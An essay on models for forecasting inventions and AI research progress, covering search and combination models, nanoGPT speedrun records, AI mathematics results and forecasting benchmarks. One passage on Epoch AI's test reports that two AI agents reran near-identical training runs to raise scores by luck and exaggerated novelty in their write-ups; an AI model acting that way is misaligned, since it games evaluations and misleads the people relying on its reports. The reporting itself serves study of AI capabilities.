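A tree may show that every prerequisite of an invention exists. Some scholars have argued that someone is then almost certain to make the invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If one member of any pair had died young, the other would still have made the discovery.

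The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce the same pattern. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two people choose the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 discoveries made more than once, and the counts were similar: 179 made by two people, 51 by three and 17 by four.

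In Price's example, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. So people can often duplicate each other's discoveries and still miss more than a third of those within reach. A list of simultaneous inventions can't show these gaps, because it contains only things that people invented.

The hourglass may be an invention that people overlooked for a long time. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older, but according to Asterisk the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europe already had mechanical clocks. A forecaster using a tree of known prerequisites would have expected the hourglass more than a thousand years too early. Some unrecorded prerequisite may have been missing, such as glass of the right shape or a reason to want an hourglass.

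The share of Price's 1,000 apples left untouched falls from 37% when 1,000 people reach for them to 14% with 2,000 people and below 1% with 5,000. Once its prerequisites exist, an invention is therefore much more likely in a field with many researchers, such as AI, than it was among medieval glassblowers.

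## Modelling research as a search with easy and hard finds

In Price's example, every apple is equally easy to reach, but in real research some finds are much easier than others, and people tend to take those first. A single-line model gives the same forecast for two fields at the same level, even if one has plenty of easy finds left and the other has almost none.

Search models can represent this difference, though not all of them do.

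### Drawing ideas from a distribution

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats research as a series of random draws, each a possible new way of making a product. A draw counts as a breakthrough, and leads to a patent, only if it beats the best technique so far. As the best technique improves, each new draw is less likely to beat it.

After N draws, the chance that the next one is a new best is 1/(N + 1), because the best of N + 1 draws is equally likely to be any of them. A fixed staff therefore makes breakthroughs less and less often, while a staff that grows by a steady percentage makes them at a steady rate. Kortum wanted to explain this pattern in the United States, where research employment had risen sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. That rise is about 4.6% a year. If the total number of draws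 grows that fast, 1,000 products will have about 45 breakthroughs a year between them.

The number of breakthroughs is the same for any distribution of ideas, but their size depends on how common the very best ideas are.

| Distribution of ideas | Effect of each doubling in the number of draws |
|---|---|
| Pareto tail: the chance that a draw beats level z is z^(−α) | The best technique improves by the same percentage |
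| Exponential tail: that chance falls by a fixed percentage for each extra unit of z | The best technique improves by the same absolute amount |
| Ceiling, with all levels below it equally likely | The gap to the ceiling halves |

Only the Pareto tail turns exponential growth in research into exponential growth in technology. After N draws, the best technique is typically at the level z that one draw in N would beat. The chance that a draw beats z is z^(−α), and setting this equal to 1/N gives z = N^(1/α). Technology therefore doubles 1/α times for each doubling of cumulative effort, so the returns to research effort, r, are 1/α.

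An r of 0.3, the estimate for the whole US economy, implies an α of about 3, which seems reasonable. The r of 5 for computer chips implies an α of 0.2, which would make a quarter of all draws at least 1,000 times as good as the worst. That is absurd, so a fixed distribution of ideas describes chips poorly, presumably because earlier advances made better ideas available.

Kortum models research as a search, but each draw is independent of the ones before it, so a forecaster needs only one number to sum up the field: the quality of the best technique. Cunningham and Shetty point out that this works only because the draws are completely random.

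### Rugged landscapes

Most research starts from an existing design and changes it. A landscape can represent this process. Each point is a possible design, its height is the design's performance, and neighbouring points differ by one change. Researchers who keep only changes that help will climb the nearest hill. At the top, any one change makes the design worse, although a much higher hill may exist elsewhere.

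The number of peaks depends on how much the parts of a design interact. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possible designs. If each choice helps or hurts regardless of the others, there is one peak and a climber will always reach it. If the choices interact so strongly that heights are effectively random, each design has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten of its neighbours, so there are about 93 peaks, and a climber will probably stop at one that isn't the highest.

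When no single change helps, progress can require several changes at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes experiments in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that would speed up the training of a small language model, then began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

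Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) are good at making small improvements to known solutions and worse at finding good solutions that are very different from them.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty's own model replaces the landscape with a set of separate finds, the apples. Humans can reach all of them, and agents can reach only a share, h. Humans find whatever remains at rate s_H per unit of spending, and agents find whatever remains within their reach at rate s_A. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, the share of finds remaining is:

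h × e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−s_H·x_H)

The first term is the easy finds, which both can pick. The second is the hard finds, which only humans can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the finds and search ten times as fast as humans for the same money, so h = 0.6, s_A = 1 and s_H = 0.1. At the start, spending on agents yields finds at a rate of 0.6 per unit, compared with 0.1 for humans. It makes sense to use agents first and switch to humans when the two rates become equal, which happens when spending on agents reaches:

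(1/s_A) × ln[h(s_A − s_H) ÷ ((1 − h)s_H)]

In this example, that is ln(13.5), or 2.6 units. About 44% of all finds then remain, about 4% within the agents' reach and 40% beyond it. Humans alone would have needed 8.1 units to get that far, so the agents have saved 5.5 units.

Another 2.6 units spent on agents would uncover only 4% more of the finds. So running an agent twice can't replace two humans, even if the agent does as well as one human on a small budget. If agents did all the work, a team of humans with the same budget would overtake them after about 9.2 units.

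The example also shows how one number can mislead. Suppose humans working alone have left 44% of the finds in another field, having picked easy and hard ones at the same rate. Then 27% of all the field's finds remain within the agents' reach and 18% remain beyond it. One unit of agent spending would pick 17% of all the field's finds, compared with 3% in the field that agents have already searched.

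### A jump or a lasting speed-up

After the switch, humans continue to find a tenth of what remains per unit of spending. The field stays 5.5 units ahead of where it would have been.

Single-line models usually treat AI as extra research effort. If AI doubles the effective effort of a constant staff, the field reaches every later level in half the time. Its lead grows with spending on humans, from 10 units ahead after 10 units of spending to 20 ahead after 20. A forecaster who sees agents make a burst of progress could expect either a growing lead like this or a fixed one.

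A new generation of agents with a longer reach would produce another jump. If h rose from 0.6 to 0.8 just after the switch, half of the untouched hard finds would become easy. With frequent releases, the jumps would look like steady, fast progress, and the two kinds of model would be hard to tell apart until releases slowed. Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which finds extend the agents' reach, which can make progress self-sustaining.

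The basic model has no limit on computing power for experiments and no people who use agents as assistants. It also assumes that human discoveries never create new easy finds. This assumption matters most for the forecast, because if each hard find opened up several easy ones, agents would always have more to do, and the result would be closer to a lasting speed-up.

### The nanoGPT speed records

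The best public record for testing these ideas is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified each record by the depth and origin of its idea. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as installing a faster software library, together made training about 21 times faster, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deep ideas.

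Contributors invented the core idea of only one of the first 20 records, and mostly imported or adapted the rest. They invented the core ideas of a third of the later records. This increase is roughly what a model with easy and hard finds predicts. But hard finds sometimes come before the easy ones have run out. The one early invention, a training method called Muon, was the third record. It cut the training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it.

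Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and two saved only about 1% each. But recent human records looked similar, so METR concluded that it could not tell from four cases whether agents' ideas are shallower. One of the agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR (2026) ran a more direct test, giving six AI models budgets of around $10,000 and starting them from record 78. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a human needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. On that estimate, which is very uncertain, humans would overtake the agents at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their programs, but GPT-5.5 and Claude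 Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Agents had already contributed to the starting program, which in the apple-picking model leaves fewer easy finds for the next agent.

Agents did better on a program that only a human had tuned. Cunningham and Shetty describe how, in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a program for training a similar model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all the changes it kept, but did not consider them novel research.

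Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI training, used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. By the time of the company's larger experiment, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Eighteen models without internet access started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

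Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 in the following week or so, a sharp slowdown of the kind the apple-picking model predicts. None of the AI models found a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect observed that nearly all of them had similar ideas, and that the best models ran their experiments more carefully, repeating borderline tests and returning to ideas that had failed earlier. This suggests that AI models differ in s_A as well as in h, and that a forecaster can't infer an agent's reach directly from where it stops, because a careless agent may discard finds within its reach.

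### Tests of invention and judgement

The speed records mostly reward small improvements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. In the human method, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, a strong existing method to start from, and no internet access.

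Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were.

A lack of ideas does not fully explain these results. Two newer models had probably learned the human method from their training data but still failed to match it. One of them tried to build it and gave up after several bad experiments. In the apple-picking model, the method would count as an apple that they failed to pick even though it was within their reach in principle.

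Researchers also rejected agents' work in a test by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that CRUX has the researchers who wrote a study grade the agents' papers on the same subject. These researchers may favour their own approach, but they are also well placed to notice a superficial answer.

Agents look much stronger when someone else chooses the problem and supplies a clear score. In *TasteVal*, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best human experts, though the 95% range for its advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

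Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If efficiency mainly reflects search speed and final scores partly reflect reach, speed has recently grown much faster than reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 of the submissions against the research literature. None contained an invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. They combined known methods in 72% of their submissions and modified a known method in 8%. Forty hours of computing time may be too little for invention, so this result can't show that humans can make harder finds than AI can.

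### More than hill-climbing

The philosopher Toby Ord warns that forecasters too often assume AI research is only hill-climbing, or making a series of small improvements. He thinks further progress may depend on rare ideas such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. In July 2026 he saw no sign that AI could produce such ideas, but he does not rule out that small improvements will be enough.

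Shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the speed-up in the nanoGPT records, which seems to count against this warning, but many of those ideas came from elsewhere. One record cut the training time by about 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a new software tool. Adopting it was easy only because other engineers had done the hard work of building it. Without outside ideas, contestants would have run out of easy finds much sooner.

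Researchers also have to choose which projects to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so the result measures only agreement with researchers' preferences.

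A clear score helps agents too. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it fits Ord's concern that success on tasks with a clear measure of progress may not carry over to research in which nobody knows what to measure.

Ord's warning is more convincing as a criticism of the evidence, which comes mainly from tasks with fast, clear feedback, than as a prediction of what AI will be unable to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure, so any limit that a test finds may soon be out of date, as has already happened in mathematics.

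### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty in April 2026, said AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". AI had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, and about six hundred remained. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in a mountain range. They clear the lowest walls, but they either succeed or fail and leave no markers for the next climber. He thought the next big advance in the models might help solve a few more problems.

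By the end of the year, AI had solved problems of a completely different standing:

- In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) covers the result, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem.
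- In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.
- The same month, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".
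- In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

Either AI's reach had grown, or these problems had been easier than people thought. The best way to tell which is to give successive models the same problems. FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, comes close to such a test. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, while the best model in July 2025 scored about 5%. The revision can't plausibly explain so large a rise, so AI's reach must have grown a great deal.

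Some open problems were probably easier than they looked. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes a method OpenAI published that month for multiplying very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible. Believing that no improvement exists discourages people from looking for one, so few people were reaching for this apple, in Price's terms.

This explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. Their failures are strong evidence that it was hard for people, though it may have been less hard for AI. Cunningham and Shetty define an easy find as one that the agent can reach, however hard it would be for a human.

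Earlier human work can also bring a problem within reach. The committee of experts that accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof builds on. The apple-picking model doesn't allow for this, because in it human effort removes finds but never makes the remaining ones easier.

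A forecaster who had treated Tao's remark as a fixed limit would have failed to predict any of these results. The apple-picking model would not have helped, since it shows what follows from a given h but not how fast h will rise. Repeated tests could measure that rate. GPT-6 Astra left 66 of the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark unsolved, and the number that later models solve on the same budget will directly measure how much reach has grown.

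Reach may grow more slowly in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof exactly, so a model gains nothing by resubmitting a failed proof. In Epoch AI's test, rerunning a useless method could make it look better, and people had to examine the experiments to find out that it was no better.

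## Using networks of ideas and fields to predict progress

Network models start from the idea that a discovery can become part of later ones, as movable type, paper, ink and the wine press became parts of Gutenberg's printing press. This effect could in principle make progress accelerate, whereas in the apple-picking model every discovery leaves one fewer to make.

### How fast combinations multiply

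With n ideas, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. There are 2^n − 1 possible sets of any size, because each idea is either in a set or out of it, and the empty set doesn't count.

| Ideas | Pairs | Sets of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs and squares the total number of combinations of all sizes. If people could try every combination, and a fixed share were useful, progress would accelerate dramatically.

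In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model based on combining ideas and found that growth stays limited because people can process only so many combinations. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 combinations a year. With 20 ideas, it has over 1,000 years of work. A 21st idea doubles the backlog but doesn't raise the number of tests, so progress depends on the size of the laboratory, as it would in a single-line model.

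Most combinations of ideas are useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) recounts that the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't like "chicken ice cream". Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose quality is a random draw, as in Kortum's model, and assumes that people use only the best recipe found so far. Very good recipes are extremely rare because the distribution of quality has an exponential tail.

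With such a tail, technology in Kortum's model would grow only linearly, because each doubling of the number of draws adds the same amount to it. In Jones's model, N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of draws. The quality of the best recipe is therefore roughly proportional to N, and if N grows by 2% a year, so does technology. Going from 100 ingredients to 200 raises the number of recipes from about 10^30 to about 10^60, but makes the best recipe only about twice as good.

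Taken literally, the model assumes that researchers learn the quality of every recipe, but at a billion recipes a second, the first 10^30 would take about 32 trillion years. The model makes sense only if people can rule out nearly all recipes without testing them. Jones accepts that the real limit is people's ability to process combinations, and in the model, the number of ingredients they have processed grows only because the number of researchers does.

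Jones suggests distinguishing the two models by how many valuable new ideas appear each year. Kortum's model implies a steady number, while Jones's implies a rising number because each improvement is smaller relative to the technology it improves. Annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours Jones's model, although a patent may not represent the same amount of progress in every period.

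If each ingredient takes the same amount of work to process, the returns to research effort in this model are 1. A forecaster who knew only the growth rates of effort and technology could not distinguish the model from an ordinary single-line model, so the fact that ideas combine does not by itself justify forecasting acceleration.

### When combination leads to infinity

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, worked out the conditions under which combination does cause an explosion. In their simplest model, any two inventions combine at a fixed rate μ, so the number of inventions N grows by μN² a year. The solution is:

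N = 1 ÷ (μ × (T − t))

This becomes infinite at date T, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes eight years, the following ones take four, two, one and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years.

The full model makes two changes. Each new invention combines k earlier ones, and inventions become less useful as newer ones accumulate. If usefulness declines as a power law with exponent γ, between 0 and 1, then N grows in proportion to N^(k(1−γ)). The number of inventions reaches infinity in finite time only if:

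k > 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

When inventions combine in pairs, γ must be below 0.5. If γ is 0.75, each invention must combine more than four others. If usefulness declines exponentially instead, the number of inventions still worth combining levels off, and growth eventually becomes linear, however many inventions go into each new one.

Old technologies seem to stay in use for a long time. Jones cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that new patents still incorporate more than 80% of all technologies ever developed. Ageing may therefore not be enough to prevent an explosion, but inventors' limited capacity still could. For every pair of inventions to combine at a fixed rate, inventors must make four times as many attempts whenever the number of inventions doubles. It is hard to imagine human researchers keeping up with that, though less so if AI does the research.

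Solé and colleagues fitted the simple model to US patents since 1980 and got a date of 2027. That forecast is not credible, because the same records show exponential growth during the industrial revolution and slower growth for most of the period after it. Solé and colleagues warn that it is hard to decide which years to include, because economic conditions and patent-office policies caused some of the rapid changes in the data.

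### New parts and new combinations

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how inventors combine technologies. Patent examiners label what is new about each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for example, covers using superconductors above a certain temperature for measuring and testing.

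Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew at similar rates. New codes then became much rarer, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing together. About 60% of new patents use a combination of codes that no earlier patent used, and this share has hardly changed in two centuries. The share of patents with only one code fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12%.

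Inventors are not close to running out of combinations. The codes form about 13 billion pairs, more than 1,000 for each of the 9.8 million US patents up to 2017. But the number of combinations in use has only kept pace with the number of patents, as we would expect from Weitzman's limit.

Examiners decide when an invention needs a new code, so the slowdown in codes may partly reflect their habits. Chemical structure is a more objective measure. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, divided anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of known groups and 13% introduced a new group. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group raised their company's share price more and were cited more by later patents, so counting inventions understates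 the importance of new parts.

Recombination still matters most in Teng's growth model. Without it, growth falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because new groups become harder to find. Rewarding companies for discovering new groups speeds up growth only temporarily, whereas rewarding recombination has a lasting effect. These results come from one class of drugs with fairly simple molecules.

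*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives new parts a larger role. In its simulation, each pairing of existing ideas has a 25% chance of producing a new idea. An idea can contain each basic idea only once, so ten basic ideas allow at most 1,023 ideas in all. The number of ideas first grows by about 12% a year, then levels off as the possibilities run out.

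Science can restart growth by supplying another basic idea. When Basnet and Magee started their model with five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, growth averaged only about 4% a year, with long periods of stagnation. When they started with 20, the same slow supply did not hold back growth, because those ideas could already be combined in over a million ways.

The two models suggest different bottlenecks, and which one applies depends on how many basic ideas a field has. A young field with five has only 31 combinations to try, so its progress may depend on the next scientific discovery. A field with 20 needs more people to try combinations, or better ways of choosing among them.

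### How connections between parts slow progress

The parts of a single technology also form a network, because changing one often affects others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a design as a set of components, each with its own cost. Each attempt at an improvement has four steps:

1. An engineer picks a component at random.
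2. Redesigning it affects d components, namely itself and d − 1 others.
3. Each of these components gets a new random cost.
4. The engineer keeps the redesign only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

After many attempts m, the cost of the whole technology is proportional to:

m^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γ is 1, every cost up to the maximum is equally likely. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of units produced.

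Suppose γ is 1 for two machines. Redesigning a part affects two components in the first machine and six in the second, and engineers have already cut the cost of every component in both machines to a tenth of its maximum. A redesign of the first machine succeeds if two random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 0.2, which has a chance of 0.2²/2, or 1 in 50. For the second machine, six random numbers must add up to less than 0.6, which has a chance of 0.6⁶/720, or about 1 in 15,000.

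| | Few connections (d = 2) | Many connections (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next redesign helps | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| Fall in cost for each doubling of attempts | 29% | 11% |
| Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The last row treats each attempt as one unit of effort. If A is output per unit of cost, McNerney and colleagues' result is the idea production equation with λ = 1 and β = γ × d. Difficulty then has an engineering cause, which a forecaster can look for in the design. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate.

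In most real designs, some components have more connections than others. To find the bottleneck, a forecaster can identify, for each component, the redesign that would improve it while affecting the fewest others. The bottleneck is the component for which that number is highest. It limits how fast the whole design improves, and it makes up a growing share of the total cost as the other components get cheaper.

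Cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly when a single component is the bottleneck, but it declines more smoothly when several components are equally hard to improve. A plateau may therefore mean that engineers are stuck on one component, not that the technology has reached its limit. Engineers already map the connections between components for products such as car brakes, but the value of d depends on whether the map shows whole systems or individual parts.

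Computer chips don't fit this model easily. Their β is about 0.2, but a redesign always affects at least one component, so γ would have to be 0.2 or lower. Basnet and Magee add a factor that helps to explain the difference:

yearly rate of improvement = K × A ÷ d

K is the growth rate of the pool of ideas that all technologies share. A now stands for how strongly performance responds to a change in size, rather than the state of the technology. Making a blast furnace 10% larger in every dimension raises its output per dollar by about 10%, so A is 1. Making transistors 10% smaller raises computing speed per unit of volume by about 37%, so A is 3.

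Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. The effect of size on performance (A) could explain a factor of about three, leaving a factor of more than two for connections between components (d). Across 28 technologies, rates of improvement range from 3% to 65% a year. Basnet and Magee think differences in A and d could account for this range, but they had no direct measurements of d and judged that a maximum of about 6 was reasonable.

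Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the effect of connections separately in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*. They chose six keywords that indicate interactions between components and counted them in patents from 27 technologies. Technologies whose patents contained more of these words improved more slowly, as the formula predicts. Word counts are a crude measure of design, partly because patent writers in different industries may describe similar problems in different terms.

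Basnet and Magee also describe Benson and Magee's finding that, across the 28 technologies, the number of patents in a technology had no correlation with its rate of improvement. This is hard to reconcile with single-line models. It suggests that forecasters can't judge which of two technologies will improve faster by comparing the effort behind them. It doesn't show that research effort is useless, since companies may do more research where progress is difficult. The rate of improvement did correlate (0.76) with the average number of citations that a technology's patents received within three years, so forecasters could use that average where no performance curve exists.

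### Fields that draw on each other

Whole fields depend on each other in a similar way. The model in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* extends the idea production equation to many fields at once. With the same symbols as before, the yearly gain in the knowledge K of field i is:

θ_i × R_i^λ × (K_1^(w_i1) × K_2^(w_i2) × …)^(1−β)

The weight w_i1 is the share of field i's patent citations that go to field 1, and the weights for each field add up to 1. For a field that cites only itself, the equation reduces to the ordinary idea production equation.

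Suppose two fields both have λ and β equal to 0.5, and research effort grows by 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. If each field cites only itself, knowledge also grows by 2% and 5%. If half of each field's citations go to the other, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. If effort in the first field then starts growing by 4% a year, its knowledge eventually grows by 4.25%, and growth in the second field rises to 4.75%, although nothing has changed in the second field's own research.

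The same dependence can mislead someone who studies only one field. If the fields it draws on slow down, each of its researchers will achieve less, and the field may appear to be running out of ideas.

The earlier paper *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) found that the amount of patenting in a field is highly correlated with the amount in the fields it draws on. But a field with many patents one year usually has many the next, so the amount is easy to predict without a network. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer tried to predict changes in the amount, which is harder.

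Pichler and colleagues used 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, with over 91 million citations between about 650 fields. The network starts in 1947 because earlier patents have poor records of what they cited. Fields grew faster when the fields they cited grew faster. This correlation almost vanished when the researchers redirected the citations at random, so a boom across the whole economy can't explain it, although a boom shared by a group of related fields might.

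The hindcast used a model estimated on data up to 2002 to predict the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. The network reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points compared with standard methods that ignore other fields. When the model also received the actual future growth of neighbouring fields, the reduction was 28 points.

Without information about the future, the network gave better forecasts on average in 63% of fields. It was significantly better in 41% and significantly worse in 18%. All the forecasts started from the same year, so the 15 years of results are not 15 independent tests. Even so, a gain of this size is good evidence that forecasters should look at neighbouring fields, especially when forecasting several years ahead.

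The model can't predict the birth of a field, because its list of fields is fixed. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out breakthrough technologies. The list also comes from a recent version of the patent classification, which examiners keep revising and reapplying to old patents. The hindcast therefore sorted patents into fields that a forecaster in 2002 might not have recognised.

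### Predicting which ideas people will combine

Forecasters can build a similar network from individual concepts. The 2021 Science4Cast competition used 143,000 AI papers to build a network of about 64,000 concepts, linking any two that appeared together in a title or abstract. Competitors received the network as it stood one, three or five years earlier and ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked by 2021. About 1% to 3% of those pairs had become linked by then.

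The best entries used machine-learning models whose inputs were measures of the network, such as how many links each concept had and how many neighbours two concepts shared. Simple formulas using the same measures came fairly close. When the task was to predict which pairs of concepts would appear together in at least three papers, the best methods ranked a pair that did above one that didn't more than 99.5% of the time.

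Among nearly 10 million false pairs, an error rate of 0.5% still leaves about 50,000 ranked above a typical true pair. The method can therefore discard most unlikely combinations, but it can't pick out the few that matter. A link also shows only that two phrases appeared together, and the most connected "concepts" included generic phrases such as "real world" and "experimental result".

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks using 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one, a model receives the main references of a future paper and has to write its title and abstract. Another language model scores the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real paper. GPT-5 scored 5.6, or 5.9 when it could also search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the references as the answer would score 4.3. Real forecasters would probably do worse than the models,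 because they wouldn't have the reference list. When models had to choose the references themselves, knowing only the authors, the best ranking scored 0.15 out of 1.

Predictions about whole topics were also weak. Ajith and colleagues tried to predict how each of 202 topics' share of papers would change from one year to the next. Extending each topic's past trend explained 15% of the variation. A method that gave more weight to topics with highly cited authors explained 17%. For pairs of topics, extending past trends worked best, explaining 19%. These were simple methods tested over a short period, so better ones may exist.

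Ajith and colleagues also simulated a year of AI research by predicting teams, choosing their references, having GPT-5 write the abstracts, and adding those abstracts to the literature before the next round. The simulated papers were less varied than real ones and increasingly resembled each other. The simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than real ones, so the problem arose mainly when GPT-5 generated ideas from them. A forecaster who extends a network many steps ahead in this way will probably underestimate how many directions research will take.

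### Predicting whether and when an advance will happen

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether language models could predict individual advances. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, in fields from biology to AI. They gave each of six models questions about events that occurred after its training data ended.

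The models were good at recognising which method would work. Given a problem and four possible approaches, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate in choosing the one that later worked, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose an approach itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the approach actually used, although many were feasible.

On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model scored above 53%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Letting the models search the web for material from before the cutoff helped somewhat, but they still did much worse than when they could search everything.

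This is a strange forecasting test, however, because Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from published results and made the false ones by altering details. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of compound strengthens pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. That reasoning is usually sound, but about 43% of the claims in the test were true. The scores show that the models could not tell real results from slightly altered ones, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the models could forecast a field's overall progress.

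Given the same evidence, human participants correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 AI-related events, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The events had already happened, and some participants may have half-remembered the results, although they skipped any events they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and by December 2026 even GPT-5.4 was several releases behind the leading models.

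All six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to over two years. Part of this error comes from the test only including events that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its guesses could be years too late but only about seven months too early. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic on such a sample. Always guessing the average date of the events would have beaten every model, but that would have required knowing when the sample ended.

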